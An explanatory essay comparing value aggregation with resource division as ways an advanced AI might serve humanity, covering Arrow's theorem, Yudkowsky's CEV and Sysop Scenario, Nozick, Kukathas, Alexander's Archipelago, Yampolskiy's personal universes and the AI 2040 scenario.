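# Dividing resources among people instead of aggregating their values

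## The choice between merging people's values and dividing resources among them

When members of a group want different things, they can divide resources among themselves instead of using the more familiar method, *aggregation*. Aggregation combines many people's preferences or values into one ranking or goal that governs a single outcome, as an election turns millions of ballots into one government. *Division*, which some writers call partition, splits the resources into separate portions, and each owner uses theirs as they wish. For example, siblings who can't agree how to run an inherited farm might cut it into plots. Political philosophers debated versions of division long before anyone proposed it for AI. Some writers on advanced AI now propose that a very powerful AI should give each person or community its own portion of matter, energy, territory or computing power instead of working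 out one goal for all of humanity.

To see the difference, suppose Ada, Ben and Carla jointly own a valley. Ada would most like it to be a forest, then a farm, then a town. Ben prefers a farm, then a town, then a forest. Carla prefers a town, then a forest, then a farm.

If they vote on the options in pairs to choose one use for the whole valley, forest beats farm with the votes of Ada and Carla, farm beats town with those of Ada and Ben, and town beats forest with those of Ben and Carla. Whatever they pick, two of the three would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same pattern of rankings. Scoring the options doesn't help either, because with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every option gets six.

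To get out of the circle, the three owners would have to decide how much weight each person's ranking gets. Suppose Carla lives with a sister and a son who rank the options as she does. If each person in the valley gets a vote, her household has three votes out of five and the town wins. If each household gets one vote, the circle remains. The rankings don't determine which way to count.

They would also have to compare how strongly each of them feels. Suppose each scores the options out of 100:

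| | Forest | Farm | Town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Carla | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 190 |
| Total if Ada's points count triple | 320 | 280 | 190 |

The town wins if the points are simply added up. But Ada may protest that the forest is her whole life, that Ben would be cheerful anywhere, and that one of her points is therefore worth three of his or Carla's. If she is right, the forest wins, even though nobody's ranking has changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's work, found that measuring separately how strongly each person feels is not enough to make the procedure work, because the measurements must also be comparable between people.

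The valley could instead be fenced into thirds. Ada keeps hers wooded, Ben ploughs his and Carla builds on hers, so nobody has to find out whether Ada's love of trees outweighs Carla's love of streets. A *share* is the matter, energy, territory or computing power that goes to one *holder*, the person or community that controls it. Each holder gets less than they would have by winning the whole valley, and how much that matters to them depends on what they wanted. Ben may be perfectly happy with a smaller farm, but if Ada wanted a forest big enough for wolves, a third of the valley may be close to worthless to her. Somebody also has to decide where the fences go, and whether three equal areas are fair when only one of them touches the river.

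Four more terms describe what can happen once the fences are up.

Ben has a slope too steep to plough, and Ada has a flat clearing. If they swap, both are happier and Carla loses nothing. The swap is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, judged by their own preferences. The related Pareto principle holds that if every individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) describes this principle as a normal assumption among economists.

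Carla fires bricks, and the smoke kills Ada's seedlings. The smoke is an *externality*, an effect of one holder's actions on others that the holder does not bear.

Ben works out a crop rotation that doubles his harvest, and Ada and Carla copy it. The rotation is a *non-rival good*, something one person can use without leaving less of it for others. A mathematical theorem is the purest example.

Ada hates the idea of Carla felling trees, even on Carla's own land, where Ada can't see it and it doesn't affect Ada's land. This is a *nosy preference*, a preference about what happens in another person's share or private life. The definition of a Pareto improvement counts all preferences, including nosy ones. So if Ada minds enough, a trade between Ben and Carla may not be a Pareto improvement, even if it never affects Ada's land.

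One could say that the smoke harms Ada, while her distress at the felling is not a real harm. John Stuart Mill drew roughly that line in 1859. According to *J. S. Mill’s Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), he held that people have interests distinct from their preferences, and that each person may do as they please so long as they do not damage the interests of others. On this view, the smoke damages Ada's interests, while the felling only goes against her preferences. Graham challenges this line in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, arguing that any good reason for leaving nosy preferences out of the count must appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, and that every other preference then has some of the same objectionable features.

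### Why the question arises for AI

People have mostly got by without solving this problem, because no government has controlled everything and people who lost an argument could often outlast the winners or move away. A sufficiently capable AI could act for everyone at once, over everything within its reach, so its designers would have to say whose wishes it serves. Saying nothing would also be a choice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay for the Singularity Institute (a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) took for granted that whoever happened to program the first superintelligence would have no special moral privileges. Programmers, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else." He also admitted that they can't escape responsibility by referring the question back to humanity,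 because doing so is also a decision.

The choice concerns the *cosmic endowment*, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could eventually reach and use, including any star in a neighbouring galaxy that a spacecraft could ever get to. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, wrote of "our great common endowment of negentropy", meaning, roughly, the energy in the universe that can still do useful work. Because space is expanding, even light that left today could never reach a place now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region inside that limit the affectable universe. The longer a civilization waits to set out, the less of this region it can reach.

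Bostrom (2014), in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, estimates that these resources could support at least 10^58 human lives, if the observable universe holds no other civilizations and if minds running on computers count. The estimate depends on guesses about technology that nobody can check, so its exact size shouldn't be relied on. Still, by this estimate, an equal split among eight billion people would give each person enough resources for about 10^48 lives.

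Having that much to go round might end the conflict among people who mainly want a good life of their own. But an unsigned comment beneath Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web outline of Yudkowsky's proposal, objects, it seems rightly, that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. Acting on any such wish takes resources, so these wishes compete however large the total is. For example, someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist would have a use for every additional galaxy.

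### Coherent extrapolated volition

The main proposal for aggregating people's values is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, the AI should act on the wishes people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

In Yudkowsky's usage, a person's "volition" can differ from their stated choice. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, believing the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others from Steve, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The definition includes the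 phrase about growing up together because people change through contact with each other. An AI would get people wrong if it extrapolated each of them as if they had spent their life alone in a padded cell.

After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the AI would look for places where they "cohere rather than interfere". Wishes cohere when many extrapolated people strongly agree and there is no strong disagreement from others. Yudkowsky says this is not simply a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. The AI would also need much wider agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to keep it out of one.

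Later in the same essay he took some of this back. He came to regard the rules about coherence and influence as guesses about what would make "a Nice Place to Live", which people might adopt afterwards, and he worried that compromise would be almost impossible to remove if it were built into the design from the start. In his final description, CEV's job is to work out what arrangement people want, which could look nothing like CEV.

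In the valley, an AI following CEV might find that all three owners, on reflection, would hate to see the river poisoned, and it would protect the river. It might find that Ben would come to favor the forest after living in it for a year, so the owners agree more than their vote showed. Or the three might still disagree however long they thought. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a rogue AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, and a friendly AI should prevent the destruction and stay out of the choice of toppings.

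The pizza case is easy because people can each have their own pizza, though Arbital doesn't say so. Leaving a disagreement alone works when the thing in dispute already comes in separate portions, and the valley doesn't until someone divides it. For cases where only one option is possible, Arbital gives the example of two people who want different juices from someone who can bring only one kind. It suggests looking for a juice that both like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, with a coin toss to settle who wins. This is sensible for juice, but a coin toss is much harder to accept for the valley, let alone the cosmic endowment.

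Arbital's version of aggregation gives equal weight to everyone now alive, mainly because this is a simple boundary that includes everybody who could object to being left out. Animals and the dead get no extrapolated vote, but living people who care about them can use some of their own influence on their behalf. The commenter finds this choice far from obvious, since a rich person might argue for weights that follow present influence, a traditionalist for counting every human who ever lived, and a mother of many children for counting future generations. The commenter thinks a dictator who tried to be fair by dividing everything equally among the living would also face justified complaints. Dividing resources therefore raises the same question of who counts.

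Arrow's theorem is the standard reason to doubt that anyone can merge people's values fairly. Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure for turning every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all three of these conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it lets no single person dictate the result.

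Arrow's theorem does not directly refute CEV, because Yudkowsky did not propose a voting rule. He said that CEV doesn't require one exact set of rules, and that the AI must never force people's wishes to cohere. If humanity turns out not to want anything coherent, the AI should stop without giving an answer. Arrow's conditions require a full ranking whatever people want, so they don't apply to an AI that may decline to answer.

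But declining to answer leaves the valley undecided. Majority rule also returns when Yudkowsky discusses what happens if extrapolated people split into camps. He accepts as "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity might vote to shut the other 20% out of the process. He considered the obvious remedy, an AI that gives every individual their own wish, and in 2001 had sketched an AI that hands out individual shares, which he called the Sysop Scenario. By 2004 he thought this was the wrong starting point, because a collective process can later choose to divide, while a divided one has no way to choose to merge.

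People who favour division think he gave up the better idea. Whether they are right depends on which decisions people no longer have to make together once each of them holds a share, and which they still do. The shared decisions that remain include who gets a share, how big it is and who protects the boundaries between shares.

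## Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander on societies made of many communities

Ada can keep her third of the valley wooded by herself, but much of what people want, such as living in a monastery, a commune or a city of free traders, requires other people. Political thinkers who wanted to let people live by different values have therefore often proposed dividing society into communities, each with its own rules, and letting people choose which one to live in. The whole society would not have to agree on one way of life, but it would still have to agree on some things, and the versions below differ on how much.

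### Nozick's imagined worlds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. Most of the book rests on a theory of individual rights. In the last part, he tried to reach the same conclusion without that theory by asking what the best possible world would be like.

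Nozick's problem was that the best world for one person isn't the best for another. He listed more than thirty people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and Gandhi, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, so he looked for worlds that are best for each person living in them.

Suppose Ada can imagine any world she likes and fill it with anyone, real or invented. Everyone in her world has the same power, so each can stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. Ada can leave too if she doesn't like what remains after others go. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an *association*. He calls a world an "east-berlin" if some of its people aren't allowed to leave.

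A world is *stable* if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather belong to and that they believe would last. Without the second condition, Ada's preference for a world where everyone works for her would make her present world unstable, even though she knows the others would leave. The definition is circular, because a world that lasts is just a stable one. Nozick noticed this but didn't resolve it. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, thinks the circularity is harmless because one can expand the definition one world at a time, even if the process sometimes never ends.

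Nozick concluded from this that an association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own, since such a group would secede. So a king who exploits everybody can't have a stable world, because his subjects would do better in the same world without him. Game theorists use a closely related idea, the *core*, the set of ways to divide goods that no group could improve on for all its members by withdrawing with what it has.

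He then argued that a stable association gives each member what they contribute. Suppose a village harvests 900 sacks of grain a year without Ben and 1,000 with him. The other villagers would lose by giving him more than 100 sacks, so they will offer at most that. If they offer 60, another village where his work is also worth 100 can offer 70 and still gain, and a third can offer 80. In the imagined worlds, any number of villages can bid, and they can't all conspire to keep his share down, so the offers climb until Ben gets 100. Economists call this his *marginal contribution*, the difference his presence makes to the others.

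Ada could imagine people who want nothing more than to be her slaves, and they would never leave. To protect the argument from such cases, Nozick forbade imagining people in ways that the imaginer knows will produce such wishes. As an exception, he allowed the people of a world to live by another principle, such as equal shares, if they all accept it. Anyone who stops believing in it will move. He granted that some of the principles people accept might be atrocious.

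Nozick didn't prove that any stable association exists, and he gave a case in which none does. Suppose a community of n people produces n² units of whatever they value and splits them equally, so that each gets n. Ten people get 10 each and eleven get 11 each, so everyone always does better by moving to a bigger community, and no finite one lasts. These numbers are also a problem for the claim about contributions. Ten people produce 100 units and nine produce 81, so each of the ten contributes 19. Giving each of them 19 would take 190 units, but they have only 100. So the rule can't hold for everyone when people gain a great deal by working together, and such gains are a large part of why people live in societies.

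Nozick thought stable associations were more likely to exist because people can receive more than others give up for them. If Ben simply enjoys living among these villagers, he gains a lot and they give up nothing. This doesn't show, however, that there are any stable associations.

### From imagined worlds to real communities

For the real world, Nozick proposed a *framework* of many communities that people may enter if the members accept them, leave when they wish, and reshape from within. Monks, communists and libertines could all try to build the community they want and persuade others to join. Because members accept its rules by joining, a community could ban certain books or require equal sharing, though Nozick's state may impose neither.

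A central authority would prevent communities from invading one another, settle disputes they can't settle peacefully and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick equated the whole framework with the minimal state. He didn't work out how people would choose the authority or keep it within its role, and said he had nothing special to add to what others had written on federations and checks and balances.

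He listed four differences between the imagined worlds and this framework:

1. People can't create the companions they want, so a community that someone would love may never find enough members.
2. Real communities affect one another, which leads to disputes and a need for defence. One imagined world can affect another only by attracting its members away.
3. Finding out about other communities and moving to them costs something.
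4. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they don't leave.

These are large differences, and an arrangement close to an ideal can be worse than one quite unlike it. Nozick didn't assume that the closest available arrangement was the best. He claimed only to make a case that the framework is better than arrangements further from the model.

Part of that case doesn't depend on the imagined worlds. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he argued, nobody could work out its details by thought alone, because people and their relationships are too complicated. It would be better to let people try many communities and abandon or change the ones they dislike. He called this a filter and compared it to evolution, with the advantage that people can retry a failed idea when conditions change. If everyone ended up choosing the same kind of community,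 that would be a good result. He also thought nearly all utopians could accept the framework, since each expects people to eventually adopt his own vision. The exceptions are those who would force everyone into one pattern. In the valley, Ada would be one of these if she insisted that Carla's land stay wooded too.

The filter argument is persuasive about designing societies from scratch, but it relies on people leaving communities that suit them badly. Bader points out that a community can last even though its members know of a better one, because moving is expensive or someone stops them from leaving. He concludes that a community's survival shows that its members think it the best only if moving costs nothing and nobody coerces them. Bader also criticizes the other arguments for the framework, and says that Nozick never explained exactly how his considerations support the minimal state.

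### Kukathas and the freedom to live apart

In Nozick's framework, people compare the available communities and join those that suit them. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, gave a different reason for letting communities run themselves, which is that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. People may form groups and live by their rules, and members who can't accept those rules may leave.

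*Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that this put Kukathas at odds with left-leaning liberals, who wanted the state to grant minority groups special rights to protect their cultures, and also to make the groups respect the liberal rights of their own members. He rejected both demands. His state would not, for example, fund a religious minority's schools or forbid its elders to expel anyone for marrying outside the faith.

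The title's image of an archipelago replaces older pictures of society as a body with one head or a ship with one captain. Kukathas described an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities. In Big Think's transcript *Plato and Hobbes*, he says he was partly thinking of its opposite, the Soviet labour camps that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn described in *The Gulag Archipelago*. The authorities ruled those camps from above, and the prisoners couldn't leave.

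One of Kukathas's examples shows how far he is from Nozick. It concerns a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his own district and so is in no position to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. According to Norton, Kukathas suggests that this man may have an interest in keeping challenges to his worldview away, and none in seeking them out. Many philosophers disagree, because they think a good life includes being able to examine and revise one's beliefs.

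People in Nozick's worlds compare communities and pick the best, but the fisherman never does. Kukathas would leave the fisherman's village alone because he thinks nobody should make people live against their conscience. Nozick's reason is that people with different wants will get closer to what they want if they can choose among many places.

Nozick and Kukathas also disagree about justice. In Nozick's framework, everyone has the same rights and the central authority protects them everywhere, though a person may sign many of them away on joining a community. Kukathas doesn't want the state to enforce one view of justice inside groups, and he doubts that even convinced libertarians would agree on one arrangement. In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001), he argues that belief in individual freedom can lead to two different societies, and that a lover of liberty might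 find neither acceptable. One, the Federation of Liberty, recognises that aggression is wrong and that everyone has an absolute right to private property.

It is less clear how small the state should be. Kukathas wrote that liberal states tend to pursue collective purposes, but also tend simply to provide a framework in which people pursue their own ends separately. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) reports that he sympathises with some forms of anarchism but still allows that a state may have a role. The right to leave seems to require at least some such role. If a group's elders stop members from leaving, somebody outside the group has to make the elders let them go. Whoever does so is enforcing a common rule on every community, including those where people don't accept it.

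### Alexander's archipelago and its government

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander started from a harm principle much like Mill's and argued that it works badly whether harm is defined narrowly or broadly. If harm means only violence and theft, nobody may object to a tobacco billboard, even though it will lead some people to smoke who otherwise wouldn't. If harm includes indirect harms, everyone can claim that other people's way of life damages society, and people go back to fighting over whose values to impose.

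His solution is a fantasy. A wizard reveals a new archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Religious conservatives build a town without sexual deviancy, libertarians build one without business regulations, and people who want to lose weight build one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. The wizard then gathers the communities under a united government, or UniGov, to which Alexander gives these tasks:

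- It runs an army, which all the communities pay for, and uses it against any community that invades another.
- It stops communities from damaging others, for instance through carbon emissions, and sends in the army if they refuse.
- It prevents any community from pushing media or technology on one that doesn't want them.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies, and destroys any community that coerces people into staying.
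- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It governs a capital that is open to everyone, for people who don't want to live anywhere in particular.
- It provides a ship to anyone who can gather enough supporters to settle empty land.
- It collects taxes, with an extra charge for people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

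Later in the essay, when he considers white and black separatists, he adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones.

Alexander compares this with Nozick's utopia and says that UniGov "does very very little". That is hard to reconcile with the list. A minimal state may not run classes or move money between communities, though Nozick did think that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist. The class also breaks one of UniGov's own rules. Each community is supposed to decide how much contact it has with outside ideas, but a town of strict Christians has to let an official tell its children about the lesbian town on the next island. There is a good reason for this, since children who don't know that they can leave aren't free to. But the strict Christians have to allow the class even if they don't accept that reason.

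The argument about harm also arises between communities, because UniGov must decide which effects of one community on another count as damage. Carbon is an easy case. But suppose a casino town grows up an hour by ferry from a community that forbids gambling, and that community's young men keep going there. The casino town hasn't invaded anyone or broadcast anything, but the other community may feel that it is being ruined. The essay gives no rule for such cases.

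Readers have objected that the essay doesn't explain who serves in UniGov, who writes the lessons or what stops UniGov from abusing its army, and that it gives islanders no vote in the government they pay taxes to. This is the strongest criticism, and it mostly succeeds. Alexander does say that in his fantasy people are proud of the Archipelago and happy to pay, but that describes a government already working well. Moving to another island doesn't help someone who objects to UniGov, because UniGov rules all of them. Nozick at least acknowledged this gap in his own scheme. But the criticism doesn't show that islanders would be worse off than under an ordinary government, which has to settle these questions and many more.

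A weaker complaint is that a story about a wizard can't teach anything about politics. Alexander offered the Archipelago as a pure case to compare real societies with, and the advice he drew from it is modest and can be assessed apart from the story. He thought a Canadian province should accredit a conservative Christian law school that banned sex before marriage, and that people should feel free to spend their lives in like-minded circles online.

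### When choosing can replace agreeing

Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander share the premise that people who can choose among communities don't have to agree on one. Alexander doubted that people would use this choice. Americans can move freely between fifty states that differ in taxes, crime and gun laws, and few move for political reasons because they have homes, jobs, friends and family where they are. Yet he also pointed to Jews who left Eastern Europe for America and black Americans who left the South. Moving disrupts people's lives, so they usually do it to escape terrible conditions and seldom for a small improvement.

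Suppose Carla rates her life in her community at 70 out of 100 and expects 90 in another, but losing her house and friends would take away the equivalent of 30. She stays, and would leave only if her life there fell below 60. The more she would lose by leaving, the more her community's leaders can impose on her. UniGov's free ticket spares her only the price of the journey, which for most people is the smallest part of what they lose by moving. For the same reason, low migration between American states is weak evidence that people are content. They may like their state, or they may just find it too much trouble to move, a distinction Bader drew.

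Nozick recognised that it is fairer to say "don't join" to a newcomer than to say "leave" to a lifelong resident of a place that is changing. He suggested that people joining a community could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community departs from an agreed structure, and they could use the money to move. This might work well for adults who arrive with something to offer, but it does nothing for people who grew up there and never signed a contract.

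For Nozick, people must also know what other communities exist, because staying in one is evidence that it suits them only if they know of others. The fisherman in Kelantan stays, but he has had little to compare it with. On Kukathas's view that hardly matters, provided nobody forces him to act against his beliefs. Kukathas therefore can't claim, as Nozick does, that people will end up somewhere close to what they want.

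There also have to be enough communities. If people care about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether to allow private property or require worship, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A country of ten million people in which a viable community needs 10,000 members has room for at most 1,000 communities, so some combinations will be missing, starting with the least popular. With twenty questions there are over a million combinations, and fewer than ten people for each. Nozick accepted that most people would have to settle for the nearest match. He was right that a choice among 1,000 communities will usually bring people closer to what they want than a single community would, but the nearest match might be quite far off for somebody whose deepest commitment is rare.

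A community that suits someone is no use to them if its members won't let them in. In Nozick's framework, no community has to admit people who are ill and will cost more than they contribute, so they depend on the generosity of others. Alexander proposes an open capital that would admit them, and everyone would have to help pay for it.

Alexander also conceded that the real world lacks his archipelago's great advantage, unsettled land. The cosmic endowment would supply far more of it than his wizard did, so groups could found communities without first finding a place that nobody else wanted. It would do less to make leaving a community easier, because someone who wants to live near their parents would still have to live where their parents do.

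## Proposals for an AI that gives each person a share

In Alexander's story, a wizard hands out the islands and UniGov guards them. Several writers on advanced AI propose giving both jobs to an AI. Their proposals differ over what people receive, who receives it, what they may do with it and what may pass from one share to another. They differ less over the *enforcer*, the AI or institution that guards the boundaries between shares and applies the common rules. When the shares consist of matter, energy or simulated worlds, the enforcer is usually an AI too powerful for anyone with a share to resist.

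### The Sysop Scenario

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) sketched what he expected a benevolent AI to do once it had far outgrown human intelligence. It would develop nanotechnology, machines that build things almost atom by atom, as quickly as it could. It would then become, or build, a *Sysop* (slang for the person who runs a shared computer), a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. The Sysop would sweep Earth with tiny machines and offer everyone alive a choice. They could upload, to live on as minds running on a computer, and receive "a six-billionth share of the Solar System", or they could stay on Earth, permanently or while they decided. About six billion people were alive in 2001, so the shares were equal. Wealth would not affect the size of a person's share, since such an AI would have no use for money.

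The planets together weigh about 2.7 × 10^27 kilograms, so dividing them equally among six billion people would give each person about as much mass as a rocky asteroid 70 kilometres across. Including the Sun would make each share more than 700 times heavier.

Yudkowsky thought it would be fair to leave Earth to the people who stayed if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Thirteen million people would be enough if only the planets count, and 18,000 if the Sun counts too. Under this rule, a tonne of Earth is worth the same as a tonne of Jupiter. But Earth is where everybody's home and ancestors are, and someone who uploads may still mind losing their part of it.

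Holders could do what they liked with their own matter. To show how little the Sysop need interfere, Yudkowsky imagined someone who hates supervision. She would not notice the Sysop until she tried to turn her matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Then she would get an "illegal operation" error, as a program does when it attempts something its operating system forbids. He admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, and meant only that an all-powerful AI need not be meddlesome.

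Police usually arrive after someone has fired the laser, whereas the Sysop makes firing it impossible. To do that, the Sysop has to know what people are building and where they are aiming it, so it would have to watch all the time even if it hardly ever interfered. Yudkowsky expected it to watch Earth too, and hoped it would do so unobtrusively.

Yudkowsky arrived at the idea of a single Sysop partly by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads who live in polises, computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are independent and at peace, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why. He argued that among enough independent polises, one would sooner or later attack the rest. If defences were too strong for that, the rulers of a "hell polis" might torture the minds inside it, and nobody outside could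 break in to stop them. He argued that a Sysop underneath every community would prevent both.

People could still form communities on top of the Sysop, each with its own rules. Yudkowsky called these "Sysop skins", though he doubted the future would look like that, because it didn't seem strange enough to be real. The Sysop would then do the job of the central authority in Nozick's framework, except that no community could overthrow it.

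Yudkowsky didn't think programmers get to decide any of this. A Friendly AI, his name for one that reliably benefits people, would choose a Sysop only if it predicted better results from one. He listed claims that, if true, would lead it to leave many civilisations independent instead. It might be unsafe to trust any single entity with power, or to rely on one system. It might be wrong to impose any one moral rule on everybody. Or people who hate having a Sysop might suffer more under one than the victims of hell polises would without one.

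He described all of these as factual claims, but the one about moral rules isn't factual in the sense that the AI could check it by prediction. Whether everybody ends up under a Sysop would therefore depend partly on the AI's moral views. Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would understand the philosophy behind its design well enough to correct its programmers' mistakes, but the programmers would still be responsible for how it learns to tell a mistake from a disagreement.

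The sketch has few rules about transfers between shares. The Sysop would record who owns what after the first division, and anyone who created a new person would have to give them some minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power. Yudkowsky did not say whether Ada could sell the rest of her share or lose it in a bet.

### Individual Simulated Universes

Under the Sysop, holders still live in one physical world. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a separate world. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, divides making an AI serve humanity into three steps: learning each person's values, merging them in a way everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks merging is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he would skip it. Instead, a superintelligent AI would run an *Individual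 Simulated Universe* for each person, a virtual world that keeps adjusting to what that person would want on reflection. This is in effect CEV for one person at a time. A journal published a version of the proposal under the title *Metaverse*.

The simulation would have to be convincing. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in conversation. In Yampolskiy's Universal Turing Test, a user tries to tell whether their entire surroundings are artificial. The other inhabitants could be characters without inner experience, like video game shopkeepers. The user could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the world needn't be fair or free of pain. They could live in it as an uploaded mind, or keep a body that robots look after.

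Yampolskiy claims several advantages. Nobody has to compromise, even over small details. A user who regrets something can undo it. He expects a system that serves one person to be simpler than one that serves everybody, and therefore easier to design and make safe. And if an AI fails, the damage is limited to one simulated universe.

The claims about safety are the weakest of these. An AI in the physical world has to run the simulations, divide computing power among them and look after the bodies, and if it fails, it fails for everyone at once. Yampolskiy lists this "operating system" among the problems that still need work, and leaves the security of the machinery for later. He also worries that people with extreme preferences might try to stop others from living as they choose by sabotaging their simulations or the physical world. He expects the physical world to be easier to guard once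 most people have left it. That may be right, but a saboteur who got through could reach many universes running on the same machines.

He gives no rule for dividing the computing power. The division could matter even though he cites an estimate by Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such universes, because some people's ideal worlds are much bigger than others'. If Ben wants a farm and Ada wants a galaxy full of conscious beings, her universe might need billions of times as much computing power as his. The AI would have to choose between giving them equal computing power and giving them universes that suit them equally well.

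It is also unclear what happens to families. If Carla wants to live with her actual sister, a character who behaves like her sister won't satisfy her. Yampolskiy would let people visit one another's universes, and would let two or more share one if they can agree on a set of values, with a right to "divorce". He says the shared universe would fit each of them less well. So people who live together, as most would presumably want to, would still have to merge their values on a small scale.

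Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be desirable for people to forget that they are in a simulation, because believing that nothing around them is real can distress them. This conflicts with the rest of the scheme, since someone who doesn't know that they live in a simulation can't ask to leave it or to visit a friend's. Nozick worried about communities that keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and here the ignorance would be part of the design. Yampolskiy does suggest that users might rate their universe while watching a recording of themselves from outside, which would at least make them aware of the simulation now and then.

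Yampolskiy says his approach is strictly better for everyone except people who want others to have less suitable worlds. He overlooks people whose wishes concern something outside their own experience. If Ada wants real wolves to survive, a simulation in which she believes they have survived doesn't give her what she wants, however happy she is in it.

The biggest gap in Yampolskiy's proposal is its assumption that some method will learn each person's values accurately, since all the benefits depend on it. An AI that misread Ada would build her the wrong universe, and she might have forgotten that any other existed. For early systems that don't understand their users well, Yampolskiy suggests precise wording and quotes from the Open-Source Wish Project, a defunct attempt to phrase wishes so that they couldn't go wrong. Its wish for immortality is one very long sentence that sets how fast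 the wisher's body heals, lets them change their age by saying a set phrase five times without interruption, and defines "day" and "year" by an international standard. Yampolskiy concedes that the wish is still far from foolproof, and it covers only one of the things a person might want.

### Sharing the income instead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario of how the United States, China and other countries could handle superintelligence. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, hold AI at about the level of top human geniuses during the later 2030s, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

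In this scenario AI can soon do most office work, and American voters respond with a "citizen's dividend", a yearly payment to each person. Prices of most other goods are falling fast, so the government ties the payment to computing power. It rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, an average of eightfold a year. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026) puts the 2035 payment nearer $1 million and reports that the money comes from revenue on the use of AI and robots. Both figures assume an economy that roughly doubles in a year, so neither deserves much weight. Other countries that follow the rules get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and some share of the wealth.

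The dividend gives people income and leaves the resources with whoever already holds them. Suppose a developer offers 900 a year for the whole valley, and Ada, Ben and Carla take 300 each. They can all spend the same amount, but the valley is now a town, and Ada has no forest unless she can buy land somewhere else. They also had to agree to accept the offer, which was the kind of decision they couldn't make in the first place. The money compensates people who lose a collective decision, but the decision still binds them. Likewise, an American with $1.6 million a year could buy a great deal of computing power, but governments would still decide where the chips go and how capable an AI may run on them.

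Voters can also cut a dividend they have granted, whereas someone who owns matter, with an enforcer to protect it, doesn't depend on the next election.

Sharing control of an AI project also doesn't give each participant its own share of the AI. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how several countries might build advanced AI together. Its model is Intelsat, a satellite organisation that grew out of American plans in the 1960s. Forethought doesn't claim that such a project would be right, and leaves voting shares and the sharing of benefits to later work. But a country with 5% of the votes would get a small say in what everyone's AI does, which is aggregation, rather than 5% of the AI to use as it wished.

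### Claims on galaxies

*AI 2040* also has a plan for dividing space, in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the group kept the plan out of the main text because they feared auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. A reader who commented on the announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, says everyone gets a ticket worth, on average, one ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach.

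Holders may sell their tickets, so their shares may not stay equal. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply posted on a forum, objects that people who happened to be rich when advanced AI arrived would buy up other people's galaxies and keep them forever. It compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

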